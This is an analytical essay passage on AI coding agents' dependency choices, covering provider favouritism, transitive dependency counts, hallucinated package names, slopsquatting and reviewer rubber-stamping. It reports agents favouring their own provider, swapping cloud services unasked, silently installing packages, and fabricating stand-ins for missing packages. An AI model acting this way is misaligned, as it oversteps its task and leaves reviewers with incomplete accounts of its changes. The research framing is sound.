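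When the models simply wrote code in response to a prompt, six of the ten favored their own provider by a statistically significant margin of up to 18.8 percentage points. The effect was generally larger when models worked as agents and built a repository of ten files. All seven affiliated models tested as agents favored their own provider, and the largest difference was 39.2 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

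Models also tended to repeat their early choices. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files whose tasks did not depend on the first.

Catal and colleagues stress that they measured what the models chose, not why. They did not test Anthropic's models as coders, so their results can't be compared directly with Amplifying's. Their agents also started without existing code, and an agent in a project that already runs on Amazon's cloud would probably be less free to choose. It may still have some freedom, because Catal and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that models sometimes replaced the cloud services in existing code without being asked.

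The packages that connect a program to Google's or Amazon's cloud are very widely used, so they would count as safe, popular choices in any of the studies above. But a team that has only used Amazon's cloud might be unable to judge code written for Google's.

### Rare packages and packages new to the team

A package is rare if few projects use it, and new to a team if nobody on the team has worked with it. Rare packages are often new to a team, but the second premise is only about whether a package is new to the team. The date package that a new developer remembers from her last job is rare, but she can judge it for her team. A team that uses Amazon's services may have nobody who has worked with Google's messaging package, even though that package is common.

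Stars, downloads and dependent projects measure how popular a package is. A count of different package names, like Twist and Zhang's, doesn't measure popularity directly, because a thousand different names could all belong to famous packages. None of these figures depend on who reviewed the change, so they cannot show which packages were new to a team.

A reviewer is more likely to have used a popular package than an obscure one. But there are thousands of popular packages, so an agent that chose only from these could still regularly pick one that a particular reviewer has never used.

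One large study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), did measure how many libraries were new to individual developers. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written Python functions, applied it to GitHub work from 2019 to 2024, and compared the same developers at times when they used more and less AI. When AI wrote about 30% of functions, the average for American developers at the end of 2024, developers adopted 2.2% more libraries that they had not used before, or about 51 instead of 50.

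That effect is small, and Daniotti and colleagues warn that their method is not designed to establish cause. They interpret the increase as a sign that AI helps people expand into new kinds of programming. It may be, but developers can also use a library without learning much about it, as the participants with AI did in the Trio experiment. In the final version of the study, it was experienced developers who experimented more with new libraries, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*. Experienced developers are also the most likely to review other people's code.

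The data mostly predate coding agents, and in 2024 a developer typically saw an AI's suggestion before accepting it. The study also covers the people who contributed code, not the people who reviewed it. An agent that adds packages on its own could have a larger effect than 2.2%, or a smaller one if it mostly uses packages the project already has.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is very likely true, at least for the thousands of packages that are popular but not famous. A random sample from a registry would include few of these, so a test of the premise should sample packages from several levels of popularity.

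Agents must sometimes choose packages their reviewers do not know, since they add a great variety of packages and no reviewer knows them all. This is probably uncommon in established projects, where agents mostly import packages the project already uses and many of the packages they add are well known. It is more likely when an agent sets up a new project or picks a package that has only recently become popular. These judgments are based on indirect evidence and rely heavily on pull requests from the first half of 2025.

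*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment, with no results so far. The researchers will give Claude Code and Codex 25 programming tasks in each of two languages and record when the agents write their own code, when they use a package, and whether they all settle on the same few packages. They will also measure what share of the new packages an agent mentions in its reply to the user, because an agent can install a package without saying so. The experiment has no reviewers, so it cannot show whether reviewers would know the packages the agents choose.

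To find out whether agents choose packages their reviewers do not know, researchers could start with the packages that agents added in AIDev and identify who reviewed each pull request. They could then search each reviewer's earlier public code for the same package, much as Daniotti and colleagues did for code authors, and calculate the share of added packages that no reviewer had used before. This share would be too high, because people also use packages in private work that researchers can't see. The same problem would affect packages that people added to the same repositories, so the fairest test is whether the share is higher for agents than for people.

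## How much code one approved package brings in

A package usually brings in other packages that it depends on. A reviewer who has used a date package for years may never have heard of its dependencies.

### Packages as a graph

A package registry can be drawn as a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between some of them. Each package is a point, with an arrow to every package it lists as a dependency. When an installer is given one package, it fetches that package and every other package that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

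*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) used such a graph to study npm, and later studies have borrowed its definitions. A package's reach is the set of packages that depend on it, directly or through others. Its implicitly trusted packages are the packages it depends on, directly or through others. Its implicitly trusted maintainers are the people who can publish new versions of at least one of those packages.

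Here is an imaginary registry of six packages, labeled by what they do:

| Package | Depends directly on | Maintainers | Trusted packages | Trusted maintainers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Date | Ana | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Date | Time zones, Parser | Ana | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Time zones | Files | Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Parser | Files, Text | Chen | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Files | nothing | Ben | 0 | 0 | 4 |
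| Text | nothing | Chen, Dita | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Anyone who installs Date also gets Time zones and Parser, and through them Files and Text. Files counts once, although two arrows lead to it, and Ben counts once, although he maintains two of the four added packages. Ana maintains Date itself, so anyone who installs it has to trust her too, but she is not among Date's trusted maintainers because the definition covers only the packages that Date depends on.

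Reach follows the arrows backward. A bad release of Files could affect four packages, including Calendar, whose maintainer may not know that Files exists.

The trusted packages and the reaches in the table both add up to 12, because every case of one package depending on another adds one to each column. The average number of trusted packages in a registry therefore always equals the average reach.

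### What an npm package brings with it

Zimmermann and colleagues applied these definitions to 676,539 npm packages, with data up to April 2018. They found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, so nearly all of the 79 were transitive.

The figure of 79 may be too high as an average over all packages. An average over all packages should equal the average reach, but Zimmermann and colleagues put the average reach at about 230. They also found that only a fifth of packages had any dependents. If the 230 is an average over that fifth, the average over all packages was about 46, and the 79 probably leaves out packages that depend on nothing.

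Some npm packages reached far more packages than others. Each of the top five reached more than 130,000 others, and 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of npm. In March 2016, the removal of one small package, left-pad, made a large share of npm's packages unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly.

More recent data suggest that 79 is also far from typical. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled about 1.08 million packages from a September 2023 list and found that 61.3% depended on at least one other package and 38.7% on none. Of the sampled packages, 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies.

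*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) studied 10,000 popular, actively maintained npm packages with at least one dependency each. The median package had 3 direct and 11 transitive dependencies. The mean number of transitive dependencies was 66, because a few packages had thousands.

All of these figures except Robinson and colleagues' cover only the packages that the finished software needs. Developers also use packages for testing, formatting and building code, and these tend to bring in many more dependencies. When He and colleagues included them, the median number of transitive dependencies rose from 11 to 252. In 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, it rose from 150 to 848.

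Many of the packages that agents add are testing and developer tools, which run on developers' machines. In July 2018, an attacker released a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking JavaScript. The malicious version tried to send users' files to a remote server.

### Amplification in ten ecosystems

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, compared 50 popular projects from each of ten package ecosystems. The amplification factor of a project is the number of its transitive dependencies divided by the number of its direct ones:

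amplification factor = transitive dependencies ÷ max(direct dependencies, 1)

The "max" avoids dividing by zero when a project has no dependencies, and the factor is then zero. In the imaginary registry, Date has two direct and two transitive dependencies, so its factor is 1. A project whose manifest names only Date has one direct dependency and four transitive ones, so its factor is 4.

These are the results for Maven (Java), npm, PyPI and Cargo (Rust). The fourth column is simply the third divided by the second:

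| Ecosystem | Mean direct | Mean transitive | Ratio of the means | Mean factor | Median factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | 5.4 | 74.9 | 13.9 | 24.70 | 4.00 |
| npm | 30.9 | 52.8 | 1.7 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| PyPI | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Cargo | 13.7 | 15.1 | 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Arafat writes that Maven's mean factor of 24.70 indicates that a project with 5.4 direct dependencies installs 74.9 transitive ones, but 74.9 divided by 5.4 is about 13.9. Both 24.70 and 13.9 can be right, because averaging each project's ratio can give a different result from dividing the average number of transitive dependencies by the average number of direct ones.

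Suppose one project has 1 direct dependency and 60 transitive ones, and another has 9 direct and 18 transitive. The first has 60 transitive dependencies per direct one and the second has 2, so the average factor is 31. Together, the projects have 78 transitive dependencies and 10 direct ones, or 7.8 per direct dependency. The average of 31 weights the projects equally, while the 7.8 gives the second project nine times the weight of the first because it has nine times as many direct dependencies.

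Maven's mean factor is higher than its ratio of means, so its largest factors must belong mostly to projects with few direct dependencies. This makes sense for Java, where one line in a manifest can add a whole framework. In Arafat's example, a single entry for building web applications with the Spring Boot framework brings in 47 other packages.

The median factor, 4, is a better guide to what a reviewer should expect than either of these numbers, since neither describes a typical project. Fourteen of the 50 Maven projects had no dependencies, so their factor was zero. Without them, the mean factor would be about 34, while the ratio of means would still be 13.9.

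With only 50 projects per ecosystem, a few extreme cases can change the mean a lot. The Maven project with the highest factor, 198.5, contributes almost 4 to Maven's mean of 24.70. The npm project with the highest factor, 76.2, contributes more than a third of npm's mean. Arafat's 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at 11.8 to 40.9 for Maven and 1.5 to 8.5 for npm.

Arafat's results for npm probably understate what less popular packages bring in. Arafat sampled from the most depended-on npm packages, and 40% of the sample had no dependencies. He et al. deliberately avoided sampling only the most popular npm packages, because those tend to have few dependencies or none.

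For Maven, Arafat counted only the packages needed to compile and run the software, while the npm and Cargo counts also include development packages. Development packages add both direct and transitive dependencies, so including them could raise or lower the factor. In He and colleagues' npm data, including them raised it from roughly 4 transitive dependencies per direct one to about 25, going by the medians.

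Arafat's npm projects averaged 30.9 direct dependencies but only 52.8 transitive ones, even with development packages included, which is odd compared with those figures. This is possibly because npm doesn't install a published package's development dependencies along with it, so a program could count those dependencies in the manifest but miss everything they need. Arafat reports resolving development dependencies, so this is only a guess, but if it is right, the factor for npm is much too low.

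Arafat concludes that Java projects need more attention than npm projects, contrary to the usual view. The evidence is weak because of the sample and the different counting rules. The average npm project in the study had slightly more total dependencies than the average Maven project (83.7 against 80.3). The npm project's factor was lower largely because its manifest named more of its dependencies.

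### Larger studies of Python and Java

Arafat's PyPI projects had only about ten dependencies each, but two larger studies of PyPI found more. Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues (2021), in *I Know What You Imported Last Summer*, found that half of packages need at least 14 others, and that the average in 2019 was 27. The first figure must cover only packages that have dependencies, because only about 34,000 of the 206,296 packages studied listed any in the registry's records.

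In *PyPitfall*, Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025) resolved the dependencies of 378,573 packages and reported an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies per package. The second figure is higher than the number of distinct packages because it counts a package once for every path that leads to it. By this method, Date in the imaginary registry has three transitive dependencies instead of two, because both Time zones and Parser lead to Files.

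Mahon and colleagues' data include many repeats. The packaging tool setuptools appears 7.3 million times, an average of more than 19 times for every package they studied, though an installation needs it only once. Bagmar and colleagues' figures are older but count distinct packages, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know.

*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) describes a graph of about 1.4 million Java libraries and releases. A single connected piece makes up 99.81% of it. That calculation ignores the direction of dependencies, so it does not mean that installing one Java package brings in nearly all the others. The imaginary registry is also a single piece, but Time zones needs only Files. The sample also started from the 5,000 most heavily used libraries, which makes a single piece likely.

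A small number of libraries, such as the testing framework JUnit, have a huge number of dependents, so many of the packages that a new dependency needs may already be in the project.

### How much of the code anyone reviewed

No reviewer has time to read dozens of packages, and the packages' maintainers often don't review one another's changes either. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* measured code review in the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries (npm, PyPI and the registries for Rust and Ruby), using each package's ten latest updates as of late 2021. Of the roughly 25,000 updates its tool could analyze, only 11.0% had been fully reviewed, and 36.5% had not been reviewed at all. In the median update, review had covered 27.2% of the changed code.

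PyPI had the highest median, 52.7%, and npm had the lowest, 5.9%. The npm figure may be too low because the tool couldn't trace JavaScript generated from other source code. Many npm packages contain such JavaScript, and in some of them the tool checked little more than the manifest. But even among npm updates where the tool could trace all the code, the median was only 6.1%.

The study defined review generously, counting any change that someone other than its author had merged, even if that person never read it. Of the changes classed as reviewed, 31.5% qualified this way. But the tool missed reviews done outside GitHub, which 7 of the 96 maintainers who answered a survey reported, and some unreviewed changes affected only documentation or settings.

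Eight of the maintainers objected that they worked alone, so nobody else could have reviewed their changes. That is a fair complaint about the measure, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to trust the package.

Only 5 of the 918 npm packages had every sampled update fully reviewed. A package that brings in eleven others therefore almost certainly brings in some code that only its author had checked before release. The data are five years old, and these were the most downloaded packages, which probably get more review than obscure ones. The study measured only updates, so it doesn't show how much of each package's existing code had been reviewed.

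### Do the counts overstate the burden?

Much of the code that a package brings in never runs. Arafat reports that Soto-Valero and colleagues found unused dependencies in 75% of Maven packages. This supports the point, though it doesn't show what share of the dependencies is unused. Code that never runs can't cause bugs such as misreading a date, and a vulnerability in it is usually harmless. The 21.6% of npm packages with a known vulnerability among their dependencies must therefore include many that are in little danger.

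Malicious code, however, may run even if the project never calls it. At the time of Zimmermann and colleagues' paper, npm ran each package's installation scripts with the user's own permissions, and the malicious version of eslint-scope used such a script. A reviewer checking whether the date package is safe to install therefore has to count its unused dependencies, even though they hardly matter to whether the package works.

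Many packages also share maintainers, so the number of people to trust grows more slowly than the number of packages. Zimmermann and colleagues found an average of 1.35 maintainers per package. If none were shared, 79 packages would have about 107 maintainers, but they found 39. The 10,000 most popular packages depended on only about 20 maintainers on average, although 643 of them depended on more than a hundred.

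This partly answers the objection about numbers, but 39 people is still far more than a reviewer can look into during one review. Fewer maintainers are also not always better. If one person maintains ten packages alone, the reviewer has to trust only that person, but nobody else checks their changes.

A stronger reason to discount the counts is that they include packages the project may already have. If a project already uses Time zones, it also has Files, so adding Date brings in only Date, Parser and Text. This overlap could be large in an established project. It is smallest in new projects, which is where agents add many packages at once.

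If the project keeps a lockfile, a reviewer can check the lockfile's diff to see exactly which packages are new, instead of relying on averages.

A count of dependencies does not measure their quality. Arafat concedes that 100 well-maintained dependencies may be safer than 10 neglected ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.495 between the number of packages a package trusts and the number of vulnerabilities that affect it. The count therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in vulnerabilities, so it is a rough guide at best.

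The objection holds for a typical addition to an established project. It probably brings in between zero and a dozen packages that the project did not already have, many of them small. Frameworks and development tools are the main exceptions.

### What a reviewer of a familiar package has not seen

Suppose an agent adds dateutil, a package its reviewer has used for years. In a sense she also has experience with six, which dateutil depends on, because its code ran whenever dateutil parsed a date for her. If six had often caused trouble, she would probably have noticed. So her experience covers how the two packages behave together, at least in the versions and for the dates she has used.

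The reviewer knows dateutil, but she probably doesn't know who maintains six, whether anyone reviews their changes, or even that dateutil needs it. When Zimmermann and colleagues did their study, npm's website didn't show a package's transitive dependencies or how many maintainers could affect it. GitHub's dependency view can now show her the names of packages like six, but it can't give her the kind of knowledge she has of dateutil.

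The reviewer also can't have seen versions that don't exist yet. A simulation by He et al. tested what would happen if projects left their manifests unchanged for a year and npm chose versions again every 90 days. Across the five points checked, a project had picked up 30 automatic updates on average, although the median was only 3. Fixing the exact version of every direct dependency lowered the average only to 25, because the transitive dependencies could still change. A lockfile prevents such updates until someone regenerates it.

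All of this is equally true when a person picks the package. Agents make the problem worse only if they add more packages than people would, or packages that bring in more code.

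## Package names that models invent

Models sometimes name packages that do not exist. These are the extreme case of a choice the reviewer does not know, because nobody can have used such a package or heard of its maintainers. They should also be the easiest bad choices to catch, because searching the registry shows whether a package by that name exists.

Often the installer exposes the mistake by stopping with an error because it can't find the package. But anyone can publish to npm and PyPI, so an attacker could register a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The installer would then install the harmful package without an error.

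### What counts as an invented name

Published rates of package hallucination depend a good deal on how well researchers separate true hallucinations from several things that look like them.

PyPI lists dateutil as `python-dateutil`, but Python code imports it as `dateutil`. A program that looks up imported names in the registry without first converting them to package names may therefore count a correct import as an invented package.

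An agent might also ask for a version of dateutil that nobody ever released. The package itself is real, and the reviewer may know it well.

Misspelled names are harder to separate from invented ones. If a model leaves one letter out of a real package's name, it has arguably misspelled the name rather than made up a package. Researchers can't tell which of the two happened, so they count any name missing from the registry as invented. If the misspelled name belongs to another package, the same method counts it as correct, although the project would get the wrong package.

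### The 2024 baseline

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. About half of the models' tasks were questions from Stack Overflow. A model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

Only 7% of the answers contained an installation command, the clearest sign of which package an answer refers to. So the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the task called for. They compared all the names with lists of every package on npm and PyPI in January 2024.

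The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Many of the invented names were repeatable rather than random. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

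Spracklen and colleagues got most of the names by asking a model for a list of packages, not from code that it was about to run. This is close to how a user asks a chatbot what to install, but less close to how an agent edits a manifest and runs the tests. They also counted every registered name as real, including any that an attacker had already taken, so they describe their rates as lower bounds.

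### Five newer models

In April 2026, an independent researcher gave the same tasks to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reports the results. Its fourth version, from November 2026, replaces the figures in the earlier versions.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name | Refusals | Share of other answers with an invented name |
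|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

Refusals here include answers with no usable code. The last column leaves them out and follows from the two columns before it.

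The first two columns of percentages have different denominators. Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five answers need no package, and the other five contain a total of eight package mentions. Two of those packages do not exist, and both appear in the same answer. Then 25% of the mentions (2 of 8) are of invented packages, but only 10% of the answers (1 of 10) contain an invented name.

Churilov's models averaged fewer than one package mention per answer, so their rates by answer are lower than their rates by mention. With longer lists, the rate by answer is higher. If ten answers mention ten packages each, and five of the answers include one invented name, the rate is 5% by mention and 50% by answer. A pull request that sets up a new project is more like this example, since its manifest may list dozens of packages.

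GPT-5.4-mini has the group's highest rate of invented package names by mention and the lowest by answer, largely because almost a third of its answers were refusals, which cannot contain an invented package. Without the refusals, its rate by answer is in the middle of the group.

Churilov concludes that the five models invent package names at about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is imprecise because Churilov took names from import lines and installation commands, whereas most of the 2024 names came from asking models for lists. A model may invent more names in one situation than in the other. The tasks had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates.

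The improvement in open models is probably real, since the gap is so large. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the others, while the best open model in 2024 invented 13.63% of its packages. But DeepSeek V3.2's result is weak evidence of how well the small open models that people run on their own computers would do.

The rate of invented package names depended on the type of task. Across all five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented when the task was a Stack Overflow question, compared with 4.8% to 5.4% when a model had written the task from a package description. A likely reason is that a task written from one package's description calls for something specific, and the model may not remember the package that provides it. The lower figures are the better guide for questions that people really ask.

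### Why the earlier rates were too high

The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter higher than the current ones. Those versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted any package registered between then and April 2026 as invented.

For the fourth version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries in November 2026. Churilov ran two separate lookups for each name, repeated both at least 12 hours later, and counted the name as absent only if all four showed that result. For names that existed, the package's creation date showed whether the package already existed when the model suggested it.

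These lookups account for only a small part of the drop. Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 Claude Haiku 4.5 mentions originally counted as invented, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were correct import names of real packages, such as `dateutil`. Another 51 were names of packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were names that the registry would never accept. The remaining 12 were mostly names whose status Churilov could not settle.

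The largest correction for every model was for import names. Churilov translated these with a table of about 1,157 common ones, so some correct imports of rarer packages are probably still counted as inventions. The program must also have missed some inventions, because it recognized only a few kinds of installation command and ignored manifests.

Other studies have made a similar mistake by counting Python's standard library modules as invented because package registries do not list them. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that this error inflated the measured rates of invented Python packages by up to 9.4 percentage points in their tests of eight small open models. Churilov looked for the same error and found no cases.

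### Names that several models share

Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. More than half differ by one character from a registered package's name, so many may be closer to misspellings than to inventions. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and documentation, which often refer to a package by an informal name, and that they apply naming conventions too broadly.

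So if a reviewer asks a second AI about a package, it may well repeat the first one's mistake. But all five models shared only 104 of the 2,282 different invented names that Churilov found, or less than 5%.

### How often someone registers an invented name

People registered 25 of those 2,282 names (1.1%) within about six months. One package carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect most of the new packages, so the other 22 could be attacks, reservations by security researchers, or ordinary packages that happen to share the name.

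Churilov was also able to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, because an earlier and longer version of the list of shared names was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026. Over that period, someone registered 1 of the 104 names now on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group.

The shared names may differ from the rest in ways that affect registration, so the main comparison used only names that four of the five models had invented and matched them with the published names by frequency and length. None of the 87 published names in this comparison were registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished names.

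With so few registrations, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower among published names to one 2.5 points higher. If 1% of unpublished names are registered, the data are consistent with publication tripling that rate. Churilov calculates that the study could reliably have detected a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%.

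The list may also have had few readers. One archived copy had 20 downloads, and one other user kept a public copy of the repository. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a well-known website published such a list.

Churilov also found that the models still suggest at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware, although the registries had removed the malicious packages. Perhaps a name plausible enough for a model to produce is also one that an attacker would choose. For 13 of the names, npm had replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder, so someone who looked them up would find that the package exists.

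### Agents and newer models

Churilov tested models that answered in a single step, without access to a registry. The newest of them came out in March 2026. Coding agents such as GitHub's install packages as they work, so an invented name would normally cause an error, and the agent could then choose something else. That should keep most invented names out of pull requests, except those that someone has registered.

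The error may not lead to a good repair. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that when agents could not obtain a package that a project required, they usually wrote a stand-in for it.

There is little evidence on coding agents and invented packages. In *Slopsquatting*, Park tested coding agents on 100 web development tasks in 2025. One set-up checked packages against a live index. A summary from TrendAI, the security company behind the work, also titled *Slopsquatting*, reports that such checks made invented packages rarer but did not eliminate them.

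The largest recent study of agents is about skills rather than packages. A skill gives an agent a short set of instructions for one task, and people publish skills in open registries much as they publish packages. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 15,000 requests for skills to eight agent set-ups. On average, 36.9% of the distinct skill names an agent recommended did not exist.

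All eight agents could search the web and had instructions to do so before recommending anything. But a web search for a plausible phrase finds many pages about the subject, and an agent may take these as confirmation that a registry has a skill by that name, when they show only that the phrase means something. The same could easily happen with a package, so access to the web is not as good as access to the registry itself.

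The rate for skills probably overstates the problem for packages. The standard for skills dates only from December 2025, so most of the models' training data included no real skills, but it included years of text about packages. Many requests also came from forum posts for which no suitable skill existed. Claude Opus 4.7 still invented 36.7% of the names it gave, even though its training data covered the new standard, but it was tested on its own and without web search.

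Here too, the rate of invented names depends on how it is counted. Claude Code named 234 different skills, and 81 of them (34.6%) did not exist. But those 81 names came from a set of 15,000 requests, and Claude Code recommended no skill for 90.9% of those requests.

People can spread an invented name after a model has produced it. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, written for the security company Aikido, describes one case, in which the name of a nonexistent npm package had appeared in 237 GitHub repositories by January 2026. People had copied the name from one set of agent instructions to another, and had even translated instructions that contained it, apparently without looking it up. Eriksen registered the name to keep it from attackers.

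Testing pull requests directly for invented package names would take little time. Twist and Zhang found that agents had added 1,119 different packages in AIDev's popular repositories. Checking all of them would take about twenty minutes at one lookup per second, the limit Churilov used. The test would also require each package's creation date, to find names that did not exist when the agent proposed them.

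### A much higher rate for Rust

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) report a far higher rate for Rust, whose packages are called crates. They gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, and found 48,494 mentions of crates, 22.23% of which did not match a list of real crates. The rate ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

Of the apparent inventions, 45.47% were parts of Rust's standard library or other modules that the models had referred to as if they were separate crates. Removing that share would lower the rate to about 12%. This estimate is rough because the paper analyzes 13,332 remaining cases, more than the 10,779 inventions in the main experiment, so the figures must cover different sets of answers.

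Even 12% may be too high. The extraction rules treat whatever comes before the first double colon in a path as a crate, so they could count the `HashMap` in `HashMap::new` as an invented crate, even though the code is correct if an earlier line imports `HashMap` from the standard library. Several of the ten most frequent "invented" names look like standard Rust types with a stray character attached, and that character might come from the extraction program rather than the models.

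The consequences also differ in Rust, whose installer downloads only the crates in the manifest. A name that is wrong only in the code therefore causes an error rather than a download. Zheng and colleagues make this point and present their rate mainly as a measure of reliability. Comparing it with Churilov's figures does not show that Rust is five times as dangerous as Python.

### Versions that do not exist

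Sonatype, which sells tools for managing dependencies, measured how often models invent versions of real packages. In its *From Guesswork to Grounded*, GPT-5 recommended upgrades for 36,870 packages that companies were using. In 27.76% of cases, the recommended version did not exist.

GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each answer. It invented 1.7% of versions when its confidence was high, 19.2% when it was medium and 47.4% when it was low. Only 23 of the 10,235 invented versions came with a high rating, although Sonatype warns that models make dangerous mistakes "with high confidence". But GPT-5 gave a high rating to fewer than 4% of its answers, so a reviewer who trusted only those could use few of the model's answers.

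Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeats the test with models released up to February 2026. The best of them invented about one version in 16. Over the same period, models went from recommending no change for about 17% of packages to about 33%, and Sonatype attributes the improvement to this caution.

Caution explains at most part of the drop in invented versions. Even if every additional "no change" had replaced an invented version, the rate would have fallen by only about 16 percentage points, and it fell by more than 20. The newer models must also have become better at naming real versions.

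Sonatype has a commercial interest in these results. Both reports promote its service, which gives agents up-to-date version information that the models in the main tests lacked. Each model received only the package's name and current version, and had to recall from training which releases existed. An agent that can query the registry has a much easier task.

An invented version is also less dangerous than an invented package, because normally only the real package's maintainers can publish the missing version. Usually the installation fails and someone has to correct the manifest.

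Package versions that do exist may be the greater risk. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks based on Stack Overflow questions. Of the tasks for which a model specified versions, 36.7% to 55.7% included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended. One model chose a release of a popular encryption package that installs without error but has seven known vulnerabilities.

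### What a registry lookup can tell a reviewer

A reviewer can check in a few seconds whether a package exists by opening its page in the registry. If there is no page, she has good reason to reject the package, unless the project uses a private registry. She doesn't need to know the package, and a program can do the check for her. Researchers can also make invented names rarer. For example, the retraining method in Spracklen and Koushanfar (2026), *LLM Ghostbusters*, cut them by 88%.

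Asking a model whether a package exists is less reliable than checking the registry, which gives a definite answer. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real packages from invented ones more than 75% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that models did no better than chance at telling real skills from invented ones.

If the package does exist, the reviewer has learned very little, because the registries publish packages without reviewing them. The 25 names that people registered after Churilov's test would have failed a lookup in April 2026, but at least some would have passed one in November. A lookup therefore catches an invented name only until somebody registers it, which is when the name can first do harm.

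The date of a package's first release is more useful to a reviewer than the fact that the package exists. If the package is newer than the model's training data, the model cannot have learned about it in training, so the agent either found it during the task or produced the name by chance. The reviewer can ask which of these happened. Many good packages are new, though, and old ones can be compromised, as xz-utils was.

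A lookup also does not show that the package suits the project. The obscure date package from the earlier example would pass a lookup even though it duplicates dateutil.

A reviewer cannot tell that a package is invented just because she has never heard of it. Agents also choose real packages that their reviewers do not know, and an invented name looks just like one of those in the manifest. Checking for unfamiliar names would work on a team whose agents otherwise added only famous packages.

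## What rubber-stamping is and what review records show

A registry lookup can stop a nonexistent package, but someone still has to decide whether the project should accept a real one. According to the fourth premise, a reviewer who cannot judge the package tends to approve it anyway. GitHub records every approval, but the record rarely shows whether the reviewer's decision depended on what the change contained.

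### Two approval rates

Because rubber-stamping is approval that hardly depends on whether a change is sound, measuring it takes two numbers. What matters is the reviewer's discrimination, or how differently she treats sound and unsound changes:

discrimination = approval rate for sound changes − approval rate for unsound changes

Suppose Ingrid approves 90% of sound changes and 40% of unsound ones, while Omar approves 98% of sound changes and 95% of unsound ones. Ingrid's discrimination, the difference between her two approval rates, is 50 percentage points, and Omar's is 3. If half of all changes are sound, Ingrid's approval raises the chance that a change is sound from 50% to 69%, even though she misses many unsound changes. Omar's approval raises it only to 51%.

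Most studies report only an overall approval rate, which also depends on how many of the changes were sound. If *s* is the share of sound changes, then:

overall approval rate = *s* × (rate for sound changes) + (1 − *s*) × (rate for unsound changes)

When 40% of changes are sound, Ingrid approves 60% of all changes. A reviewer who approved 60% of changes at random, without looking at the code, would have the same overall approval rate. If the agents improve until 60% of their changes are sound, Ingrid's overall rate rises to 70%, even though she judges changes the same way as before. So neither the overall rate nor a rise in it can show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping.

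The fourth premise holds only if reviewers approve unsound changes at a high rate and approve sound changes at a similar rate. Similar rates alone would not show rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who rejects almost everything also has similar rates for both but keeps bad packages out.

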